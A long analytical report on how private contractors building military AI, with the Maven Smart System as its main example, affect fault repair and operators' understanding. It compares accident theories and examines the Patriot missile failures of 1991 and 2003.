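# Private contractors in military AI: effects on fault repair and on operators' understanding

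## Who builds, installs and updates military AI

Armed forces buy most of their software, including artificial intelligence (AI), from private companies. A company may design a program, install it on military networks, teach people to use it and send new versions for years. A contractor is a private company that a military pays to design, deploy, maintain or update a system. An operator is the service member who uses that system in training or operations.

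When the software misbehaves, the operator usually cannot repair it and depends on an engineer who did not see the problem. How much this matters depends on developer distance, fault response time and operator understanding. Developer distance is the number and quality of the steps by which information passes between a system's builders and its users. An engineer in the same tent is one good step away, while one who hears of a complaint through a help desk and then a contracts office is several poor steps away. Fault response time is the time from when a fault first appears until operators have a working correction, including any time before anyone notices the fault and any delay after a company releases a patch. Operator understanding is how well operators can predict what a system will do, tell when it is wrong, and know what to do then.

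Faster repair does not necessarily improve operators' understanding. A company that ships corrections every night responds to faults quickly, but its users may understand the system less well if it behaves differently each morning. Using a contractor does not always put developers farther from the front, since a government laboratory can be just as far away.

### One system, from requirement to update

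The US military's Maven Smart System (MSS) is a well-documented example. It is a decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes actions, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Such systems date from the 1970s. The early ones relied on complex decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026), whereas newer ones learn patterns from data.

MSS puts many sources of information on one map. The US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models, which pick out objects in images, mark possible targets with yellow boxes in satellite or drone video. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike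 and watch the result without leaving the program.

Normally a procurement office, which runs a military's purchases and contracts, writes detailed requirements for what a system must do before a company starts work. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. She found that for MSS, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, set goals in 90-day cycles instead of fixed requirements, while the Army Research Lab managed the main contracts.

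An integrator then combines the pieces and fits them into the equipment and procedures that a unit already has. In the years that Probasco studied, the integrator was the defence contractor ECS Federal. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, many of them as subcontractors. Palantir, a data-analytics company, began as a subcontractor, became the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software, and then became joint lead contractor. CSIS now describes it as the prime software integrator.

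The AI models often come from yet another organisation, the model developer, which trains them. MSS has had several model developers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a US intelligence agency that works with imagery, took charge of producing computer-vision models. The AI company Anthropic supplied a large language model, Claude, through Palantir's AI platform.

The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test and evaluate versions continuously. The Pentagon also has an Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the office's staff. An authorising official then accepts the remaining security risk on the government's behalf and lets the software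 run on military networks. For MSS, that official sat at the NGA until March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the role to move to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. His memo, obtained by the trade news site DefenseScoop (*DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026), also moved administration to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and purchasing to an existing Army agreement.

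Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. The data come from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. A government official can refuse to let a new version run but cannot write one. Operators cannot change the platform itself, but MSS includes a tool that lets them build small AI functions without programming. Soldiers have made tools on similar military platforms, and the Army withdrew one of them, a promotion-board aid called VECTOR, for a compliance review, DefenseScoop reported.

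### Technical data rights

Technical data rights are a buyer's legal rights to see, use and share the designs, code and manuals needed to maintain a system. In the United States, they generally depend on who paid for development. According to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the Pentagon gets unlimited rights in what a contractor develops wholly at government expense, and narrower rights in what the contractor develops with its own funds. By statute, the Pentagon also has unlimited rights in the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". The two sides can disagree about which data fall under that exception. A programme that bought too few rights may depend on a single supplier, a situation known as "vendor lock". Officials told the auditors that this can raise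 costs and lengthen repairs, though they were talking about aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles rather than AI.

Commercial software falls under a different rule, probably the more important one for military AI, in the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under section *227.7202-1 Policy*, officials buy commercial software on the licence that the seller customarily gives the public. They generally may not require technical information that the public does not get, apart from documentation of specific modifications. Under section *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software*, the government has "only the rights specified in the license" unless it negotiates for more. Toh and Ayoub list MSS licences among the Pentagon's commercial purchases. This helps to explain how Palantir can own a platform that, in Toh and Mullins' words,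 "was developed with taxpayer dollars", although Probasco heard that companies also spent their own money on the project, sometimes at a loss. Once the Pentagon buys a product as commercial software, the licence determines what the Pentagon's engineers may open, regardless of who paid for the early work.

### From a fault to its correction

A fault is any property of a system that makes it behave dangerously or wrongly in use, whether it lies in the code, design, data, model or display. Fault response time is the sum of several steps, and the contractor controls only some of them. For a licensed system such as MSS, the division looks roughly like this:

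| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody sees that the system is wrong | Mostly operators |
| Report | The observation reaches people who can act on it | The military, unless a contractor's engineer is on the spot |
| Diagnose | Engineers find the cause | The contractor or model developer; the military for its own data |
| Write the fix | Engineers change the code, model or settings | The contractor or model developer |
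| Test and authorise | Testers try the new version and an official permits its use | Shared: companies may test, the government authorises |
| Deliver | The new version reaches every affected unit | The contractor, over networks that the military controls |
| Retrain | Operators learn what has changed | The military, sometimes with the contractor's instructors |

The contractor has most control over the middle stage of a repair, when the fault is found and fixed. Suppose a report takes ten days to arrive, the company needs three days to find and fix the fault, and authorisation and delivery take another thirty. A faster company could save at most three of the forty-three days. If the company instead needs three months, because the engineers who knew the code have moved to another project and nobody else has the right to open it, the contract is the main cause of delay. Total response time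 alone does not distinguish these cases, which is a problem for much of the evidence on this subject. Operators can sometimes limit the damage sooner by switching a feature off, but this is a workaround, and the response time still runs until the repair is delivered.

Classified networks slow the delivery step in particular. According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that he could not simply switch from Claude to other models because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

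The military also needs contractors to report faults, since a model developer may find a weakness before any soldier does. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in October 2026 that, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would require large AI contractors to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

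Retraining is easily overlooked, but the growth of MSS shows why it matters. A Pentagon official told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At least half of the September users therefore had less than nine months' experience with it. In March the Army announced that it would build MSS into its own training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

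### Kinds of fault

Which step takes longest depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

A familiar software fault is a coding error, which makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. Problems can also arise when two companies' programs have to work together. In an exercise off California, the Navy struggled to coordinate drone boats from BlackSea Technologies that ran on control software from Anduril, an autonomous-systems company, and it called a safety stand-down. Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch, according to Toh and Ayoub.

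Software can meet every requirement in its contract and still fail its users if a requirement is wrong. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for an augmented-reality headset. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in the field. The next year, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. Nobody could have found that fault by reading the code, and correcting it means revising the contract as well as the software.

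A confusing display gives correct information in a form that people misread. Engineers may be slow to accept this as a fault because every number on the screen is right. Data becomes stale when a unit moves or a building changes hands and nobody updates the record. If a military agency keeps that record, the contractor may have nothing to repair.

Model error is the kind of fault specific to AI. A trained model learns to recognize a tank from examples, not from a line of code that defines one, and it tends to fail when conditions differ from those examples. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's models correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. In a 2021 Air Force test, a target-recognition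 system detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time, because the footage came from a different angle than its training footage. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new examples, which requires access to the right images, possibly classified ones. It also requires new tests, since a retrained model can get worse at something it used to do well.

Loss of service means that all or part of a system is no longer available. Jamming caused this in some of the drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. Losing a supplier can also cause it. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their military products.

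### Waterfall and iterative development

Waterfall development builds software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design and coding to testing, and users give feedback mainly during the final tests. Each organisation finishes its part before passing it to the next. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, this often produces digital systems that perform poorly and are obsolete before they enter service. It also makes faults harder to repair, because a misunderstanding from the first months may be discovered only at the end, when years of code depend on it.

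Iterative development proceeds in short cycles, in which users try each version and help shape the next. Project Maven, the Pentagon initiative that produced MSS, took this approach. The 18th Airborne Corps timed its 90-day cycles to match regular exercises, with company engineers working beside the soldiers. Both contractors and government laboratories can work in either style, so it is hard to tell whether a contractor's speed in repairing faults is due to the contract or the development method.

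### The American suppliers in late 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, at first to find objects of interest in surveillance footage. Google was its main industry partner. Thousands of Google employees protested, the company withdrew in 2018, and Palantir took over its contract. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for MSS with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The Army meanwhile folded 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Feinberg's memo of March 2026 gave officials until the end of September to make MSS a "program of record", a long-term programme with its own line in the defence budget. (The part of Maven at the NGA had become one in 2023.)

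The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, became direct suppliers a little later. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, which Toh and Ayoub identify as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not with Anthropic.

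The newcomers' contracting revenue is still small. Toh and Ayoub put it at $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir in fiscal year 2025, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. The newcomers also rely on one another. Anthropic gave the military access to its models through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use Palantir for key components. Each such layer can add a step to developer distance. For example, an analyst who gets a bad answer from a language model inside MSS may complain to Palantir, which did not train the model.

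Most of the public evidence about military AI contractors is American, because the US military buys so much and American institutions publish a lot. Auditors and inspectors general release their findings, the testing office issues unclassified annual reports, and anyone can search a database of unclassified contracts. By contrast, outsiders know about Israel's targeting software largely from press investigations and the army's own statements. Even the American record has large gaps. The contract databases leave out classified work and contain little information about whether a product met its specifications. When DefenseScoop asked Palantir in spring 2026 how the military was using MSS during the transition, the company referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

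## Theories of how outsourcing affects faults and understanding

Software development lifecycle theory, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) set out in *Machine Failing*, is the most direct account of how contracting leads to military accidents. He argues that investigators usually focus on what a crew did in the last few minutes before an accident, although a company and a procurement office may have made the important decisions ten or twenty years earlier.

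### From the contract to the accident

When a military hires a company to write its software, operators' knowledge passes through more people before it reaches a programmer. The two organisations also have different standards of performance and reliability, so a weak connection between them does more harm. Outsourced development usually follows the waterfall sequence, so developers hear operators' objections when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made at the concept stage. The figure comes from a 1984 study of aircraft acquisition, so it is weak support for a claim about modern software.

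Ding describes three ways late feedback can lead to accidents. First, people may misread a display or mishandle a control. Drones have crashed because buttons for different settings looked too much alike. Second, a weakness may go undiscovered because the developers do not know how operators will use the system. Third, operators may point out a hazard during the last tests, when a redesign would cost too much. The military fields the system anyway, and its crews have to cope with the hazard.

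These routes affect repair and understanding differently. A confusing display mainly harms operators' understanding. An undiscovered weakness delays the discovery of a fault. When the hazard is already known, people may notice and diagnose the problem in a day but wait years for the fix.

Ding thinks that software is more exposed to these problems than hardware. An ordinary refrigerator breaks down in a limited number of physical ways, such as a gas leak. A "smart" one can also fail because its owner forgot to connect it to the new wi-fi. Iterative development should help, since operators can complain while the software is still easy to change. But operators cannot foresee every use either, and Ding accepts that continuous releases without firm requirements may be the wrong approach for nuclear command and control.

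Ding's explanation for why militaries keep buying software this way is partly financial. Established contractors have close ties with politicians and officials and know military requirements well, and they might lose work under a more open process. Senior procurement officials also learned their trade under the waterfall model.

### Where the claim about outsourcing comes from

To support the link between contracting and accidents, Ding quotes what he describes as the conclusion of a review of decades of research: "The source of most serious problems with software relates to outsourcing software development." The review is a handbook chapter by Dobbe (2022), *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, to AI. Dobbe gives no data for the claim. He reasons that outsourcing adds communication steps between the people who understand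 the physical system and the people who program it, so requirements are often incomplete. He cites Leveson as evidence.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) gives the example of an autopilot expert who decides how an autopilot should work and explains this to a software engineer, who knows software but not autopilots. She writes that this extra communication step is "the source of the most serious problems with software today". The passage does not mention outsourcing, and the two engineers could work for the same company and share an office.

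Leveson writes that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed because its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines. The software met its requirements, but these left out the spurious signals and did not require the software to ignore the leg sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the surface.

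She also cites Lutz's study of 387 errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. In another study, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson found that several accidents had factors in common, including limited communication channels, poor information flow, complacency and diffuse responsibility.

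This is decent evidence that misunderstandings cause dangerous faults. However, Lutz compared kinds of error and did not compare in-house teams with contractors, so her results cannot show that an in-house team would make fewer mistakes. Leveson blamed a communication step, Dobbe then attributed that step to outsourcing, and Ding extended the result to military contractors. A contract could plausibly add such a step or make an existing one worse, but none of the three measured the size of the effect.

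Leveson also argues that mixed teams and better project management help when a programmer has misunderstood a designer, but that the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do. Seating a developer beside an operator does not by itself provide that understanding, although the two may develop it by trying successive versions.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

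Ding offers his theory as an alternative to two older ones, which focus on systems already in service. One is normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. Some are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before people can step in. A system with both properties will eventually have accidents, however good its staff. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps grow quickly, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, and no organisation can fully provide both.

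The political scientist Scott Sagan applied these ideas to nuclear weapons and showed how backup systems can add complexity and so undermine the safety they are meant to provide. Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the US missile warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began retaliation measures in response.

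High reliability organisations theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work for years with few accidents. They attributed this record to technical expertise, close attention to small failures, and a readiness to let experienced people on the front line decide, sometimes against the rules. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

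*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry differ, and he admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened. His scheme puts nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The high reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, but those records do not prove that the practices they saw there were the cause. They also observed aircraft carriers only in peacetime. Sailors can be given the power to stop a landing because stopping one is almost always safe. Air defence crews lack an equally safe option, because holding fire may let a missile through.

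Ding compares the three theories by actors, timing, idea of failure and trigger. The last two rows of the table below add what each theory implies for an investigator and for repair.

| | Software development lifecycle | Normal accidents | High reliability organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Contractors' developers and senior procurement officials | The military organisation that runs the system | The military organisation that runs the system |
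| When the key decisions happen | During contracting and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | During design, and in operation after fielding | After fielding, in operations and training |
| What counts as software failure | Development left out users' feedback | Software makes the system more complex and tightly coupled | Operators lack the training to manage the software |
| Trigger | A predictable problem that nobody addressed | A new and unexpected interaction | A mistake that operators fail to contain |
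| What records should show | Early warnings, or a problem that a user trial would have exposed | Parts that worked separately and a combination nobody had foreseen | Better-prepared crews avoiding the accident with the same software |
| What should help | Operators shaping early versions | A simpler design with more slack, or no such system | Experience, training and authority for operators |

One accident can fit all three theories. To separate them, Ding looks for a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that extra training could not have solved. Finding one would favour his theory. He also argues that bad development can produce the complex system or the unprepared crew that the older theories describe. He may be right, but this makes his theory harder to refute, because evidence for a rival theory can then also count as evidence for his. A stricter test is to ask whether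 operators would have caught the particular fault if the developers had involved them early. If operators did take part from the start and missed it, late feedback cannot explain the accident.

### The people in the middle

Leveson and Ding treat a step between developer and user mostly as a place where information gets lost. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, study integrators, whose job is to make that step work. The paper covers AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, so applying its argument to tactical systems takes some care. For instance, a system for national leaders has only a handful of users, which rules out many ways of testing a display that would be possible with a system as widely used as Maven.

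In their account, developers usually know little about military affairs and users know little about AI, so an integrator has to understand both. Before anyone builds a model, the integrator should tell the developers how people will use it and tell the users what it can realistically do. Later the job includes training, feedback, maintenance and plans for shutting the system down. Nobody notices integrators who do this well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the handover between developers and users.

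Müller and colleagues are particularly worried about the difference in power between integrators and users. Some integrators are temporary contractors or outside consultants, while the users may be generals or politicians who can overrule or dismiss them. An integrator in that position may keep quiet about a problem, even if nobody else can see both the model's limits and the user's misunderstanding. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend treating integrators as holders of complex, safety-critical jobs, with contract terms to match and regular discussions with users. However, integrators have some bargaining power, because the system cannot go into service without them.

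The paper also rates the three groups on ten areas of responsibility. Users are rated poorly at handling the system's outputs and at understanding what problem the AI is solving. Developers and integrators are both rated poorly at planning for emergencies. The ratings are based on the researchers' experience of advising technical experts, so they are informed opinions rather than measurements. If the general account is right, though, an extra person can reduce developer distance, provided they understand both sides and can speak freely. There should also be evidence when an integrator is badly placed, such as complaints that reached the integrator and went no further.

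Dobbe describes a related problem, in which designers and operators develop different mental models of a system, or working ideas of how it behaves. The designer's model comes from the plan, while the operator's comes from use and changes as crews find shortcuts or learn things the designer never knew. Unless someone compares the two from time to time, the manual gradually stops describing what the crew does. Operators with the wrong model may take a dangerous action, fail to take a necessary one, or act at the wrong moment or for too long or too short a time.

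### What a contractor gains or loses by disclosing a fault

Contractors and the military may also choose to withhold information from each other. Economists speak of hidden information when one party to a deal knows something important that the other cannot easily check. A software company knows about its shortcuts, failed tests and complaints from other customers. The military knows how it uses the product in practice, and may classify that knowledge.

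Suppose a contractor finds a fault that its customer has not noticed. Let *c* be the net cost of disclosing it, which is the cost of the repair plus any business lost through embarrassment, minus whatever the customer pays for the fix. If the company says nothing, there is a probability *q* that the fault comes out anyway. The company then bears *c* and also a penalty *P* for having concealed it. A company that cared only about money would disclose the fault when

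*c* < *q*(*c* + *P*), which is the same as *c* < *qP* / (1 − *q*).

Suppose the net cost is $4 million and the penalty is $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the right-hand side is $2.5 million, and the contractor does better by staying silent. If the chance is 40 percent, it is about $6.7 million, and the contractor does better by disclosing the fault. These invented figures show why a buyer's right to inspect software may matter even if the buyer never repairs anything itself. Inspection makes discovery more likely, so disclosing a fault can cost the contractor less than concealing it.

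The contractor's incentives also depend on the form of payment. Under a fixed price the contractor pays for the repair, so *c* is high. If the military pays by the hour, *c* can be negative, meaning the company profits from reporting faults, but it also has less reason to avoid creating them or to fix them quickly. The effect of a subscription is harder to judge, because either reporting a fault or letting the product visibly fail may endanger the renewal. Heavy penalties for concealing known faults can also give a company a reason not to look for them.

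The model shows when companies would profit from hiding a fault, not how often they do so. Engineers have consciences, and hiding a fault that could kill a customer's soldiers is more serious than hiding a billing error. Government teams also have reasons to hide faults. A programme office that admits a serious fault may lose its budget, and an officer may lose a promotion. Dobbe notes that people in many fields fail to use reporting systems because they fear that someone will use the information against them, or because nobody follows up. Both problems can occur in a government laboratory with no contractor involved.

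### The case for the specialist contractor

There is a good argument that outsourcing should make repair faster. The company's engineers wrote the system, and some may work on it for a decade, while military officers change posts every few years. A firm that works only on such systems can also afford specialists, test equipment and a night shift that no single military unit could justify.

A vendor can also learn from many customers. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours of use, a unit that runs the software for 500 hours a month would see it about once every twenty months, and might dismiss it as a fluke. A vendor with 100 such customers would see it about five times a month. Its engineers could compare the cases, find the cause and send a correction to customers who had never encountered the problem. An in-house team with one customer cannot compare cases across customers,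 even if it works closely with the operators.

Competition may also discipline a contractor in ways that it can't discipline a government monopoly, at least if the buyer can credibly threaten to leave. Ding concedes that commercial firms with few military sales have a lot of experience with iterative development, and that hiring them could reduce software failures. Some products also make faults easier to trace. In *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), a critical Small Wars Journal essay about private AI firms in war, Yilma Makonnen accepts that the firms' platforms may keep better records of how people reached a decision than the scattered intelligence processes they replace.

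The benefit of a vendor having many customers depends largely on whether their fault reports reach it. If the reports stay on separate classified networks, a company with 100 customers may learn little more than a company with one. Military use may also differ so much from civilian use that other customers' experience does not help. Changing a mass-market product to suit one army can be expensive, and Ding warns that the cost of adding operational feedback to off-the-shelf software may be prohibitive. A large customer base therefore probably helps most with ordinary software faults that many customers share, and least with faults that appear only in combat.

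### Who employs the developers, and how they work

Both Ding's theory and the case for contractors tend to conflate who employs the developers with how the developers work, although the two can vary separately. Ding's three accident cases involve contractors and late feedback from users. His contrasting case, the Air Force's own software unit Kessel Run, involves government control and iterative development. Because both factors differ, the comparison cannot show which one explains the different outcomes.

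The other combinations are possible. Maven's developers worked for companies and still revised their software with soldiers every 90 days. A government laboratory could just as easily write a long list of requirements, work for five years without consulting users, and deliver something they don't want. Ding has no case of that kind, which would show whether in-house developers have an advantage over contractors when both hear from users late.

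Some evidence suggests that companies do not inherently prefer waterfall development. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who favoured collaborative, flexible and iterative contracts over fixed requirements. This is compatible with Ding's claim that established defence contractors protect waterfall, because Bowne and Ding largely describe different companies. But Bowne studied what firms say they want from a customer, and a preference for flexible contracts does not prove that they repair faults faster.

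Who employs the developers could still matter when the development method is the same. A contractor may have to negotiate a price before making a change that a government team could start right away. It may also own the code, and may lose money by disclosing a fault. The method mainly determines when operators give feedback and how often the product changes. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare contractors and government teams that use the same method on similar systems and have similar access to operators and classified data.

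### What AI changes

Ding argues that the older accidents remain relevant because military AI will still be software. This seems right, but three features of AI give reason to question the theories.

A model learns much of its behaviour from examples. Leveson counts requirements as complete only if they are enough to tell the desired program from any undesired one. Nobody can write such requirements for a model that has to recognise every vehicle in every kind of weather. Developers rely on training data and tests instead, so much of what operators know has to reach them as examples. A soldier reporting an error may need to supply the misread image as well as a description. This makes early contact with operators more valuable, but it also guarantees less, because a model can behave well in every trial and still fail on something new. Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design" because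 it is so hard to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

Frequent updates pose a problem for high reliability theory. La Porte studied organisations with stable technology, whose people knew almost everything technical about their work. Leveson and colleagues doubt that the same practices would work where products keep changing. An operator may spend months learning when to distrust a model, and then the next version may fail in different situations. AI that writes code could make late design changes cheaper, and so make one of the routes to accidents that Ding describes less likely, but crews would still have to learn how the changed system behaves.

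Perrow's concern about unplanned interactions also applies to a product with several suppliers. A model developer, a platform company and a military data office can each deliver a part that passes its own tests, as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander did, and the combination can still be dangerous. The hidden-information problem also arises between suppliers, because the lead contractor is a customer of the model developer and may know little about why the model changed. Dobbe adds that bundled cloud services make it harder to design safety into a system from end to end.

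Makonnen argues that AI platforms determine which information operators see and which threats appear first, often in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. The argument is based on reports about Palantir's software in Ukraine, and Makonnen does not measure any errors. The mechanism matters for fault repair because an operator can question a false alarm on the screen, but a threat that the software has wrongly ranked two-hundredth may never appear there, so nobody reports a fault. Commanders whose unit has come to depend on the platform may also be reluctant to switch it off for checks.

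## Accident investigations: the Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, entered service in 1984 with Raytheon as the prime contractor. Its computer follows rules that programmers wrote and does not learn from examples, but it does a job that armies now want AI to do. It sorts objects on radar, labels some of them hostile, and can fire without waiting for a person. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Ding's *Machine Failing* uses both wars as evidence that contractors and late feedback from users lead to accidents. The investigations are detailed enough that readers can check who made many of the decisions.

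### The clock at Dhahran

The missile, a Scud, hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February 1991. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot unit called Alpha Battery was guarding the air base there but never fired.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a small timekeeping error. When the radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to work out where it should appear next. It then searches only that patch of sky, known as the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer does not find the target.

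Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To predict a position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 binary digits. It cut off the rest, so its stored value for a tenth of a second was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, and in that time the error adds up:

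100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The General Accounting Office put the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed the auditors give elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. Both distances far exceed the shift of about 137 metres at which Patriot lost its target. The system reached that shift after some 20 hours, so Alpha Battery had probably been unable to track a Scud for more than three days.

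The Patriot's slow clock became dangerous because programmers had not finished an improvement to the software. The computer uses the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors cancel. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains that about half a dozen places in the program needed a more accurate way of converting the time, but programmers had inserted it in only some of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors did not cancel.

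### Five days to write the fix, ten to deliver it

Patriot had no built-in recorder that could have shown the drift. External recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them on the Patriots they controlled and shared the data with the US Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama.

| Date in 1991 | Event | Days since the data arrived |
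|---|---|---|
| 11 February | The Project Office receives the Israeli data | 0 |
| 16 February | It releases corrected software | 5 |
| 21 February | It sends a warning to Patriot users | 10 |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks | 14 |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran | 15 |

The fix took five days to write and ten to deliver. Army officials attributed the delay to arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Saving two days at any step would have brought the software there the day before the attack, leaving time to install it, which took an hour or two. The full fault response time was longer than fifteen days, because the fault was in the software before anyone measured it.

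A better warning might have prevented the failure without any new software. Restarting the computer reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes. The Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 percent, the point at which Patriot loses its target, after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit, and their message said only that "very long run times" could cause a shift and that a software change was coming. They assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Alpha Battery must have begun its last run by about the day they sent the message.

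Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. The General Accounting Office's account also shows a disconnect, but between users and Army officials. The Project Office received the data, changed the code and wrote the warning, and the auditors never name Raytheon. Raytheon had designed the software, according to Ding, and its engineers may have helped with the repair, but it was Army officials who misjudged how soldiers were using the equipment.

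Consulting operators earlier, as Ding's theory recommends, probably would not have exposed this fault. Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Operators trying an early version would have had little reason to leave it on for four days. Regular contact with operators after August 1990 would have been more useful, because batteries were then taking up permanent positions to defend against Scuds. The Project Office modified the software six times during the conflict, so it was already working in short cycles, but it lacked a reliable way to find out how long the batteries were running.

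Even a corrected battery might have missed the Scud. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Three incidents in 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, and a third fired on a Patriot battery. Army psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units and two friendly aircraft destroyed, a rate of 18 percent. Ding counts 12 engagements and three friendly-fire incidents, or 25 percent, because he includes the aircraft's attack on the Patriot battery.

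The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence, and that nobody faced charges or discipline because the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

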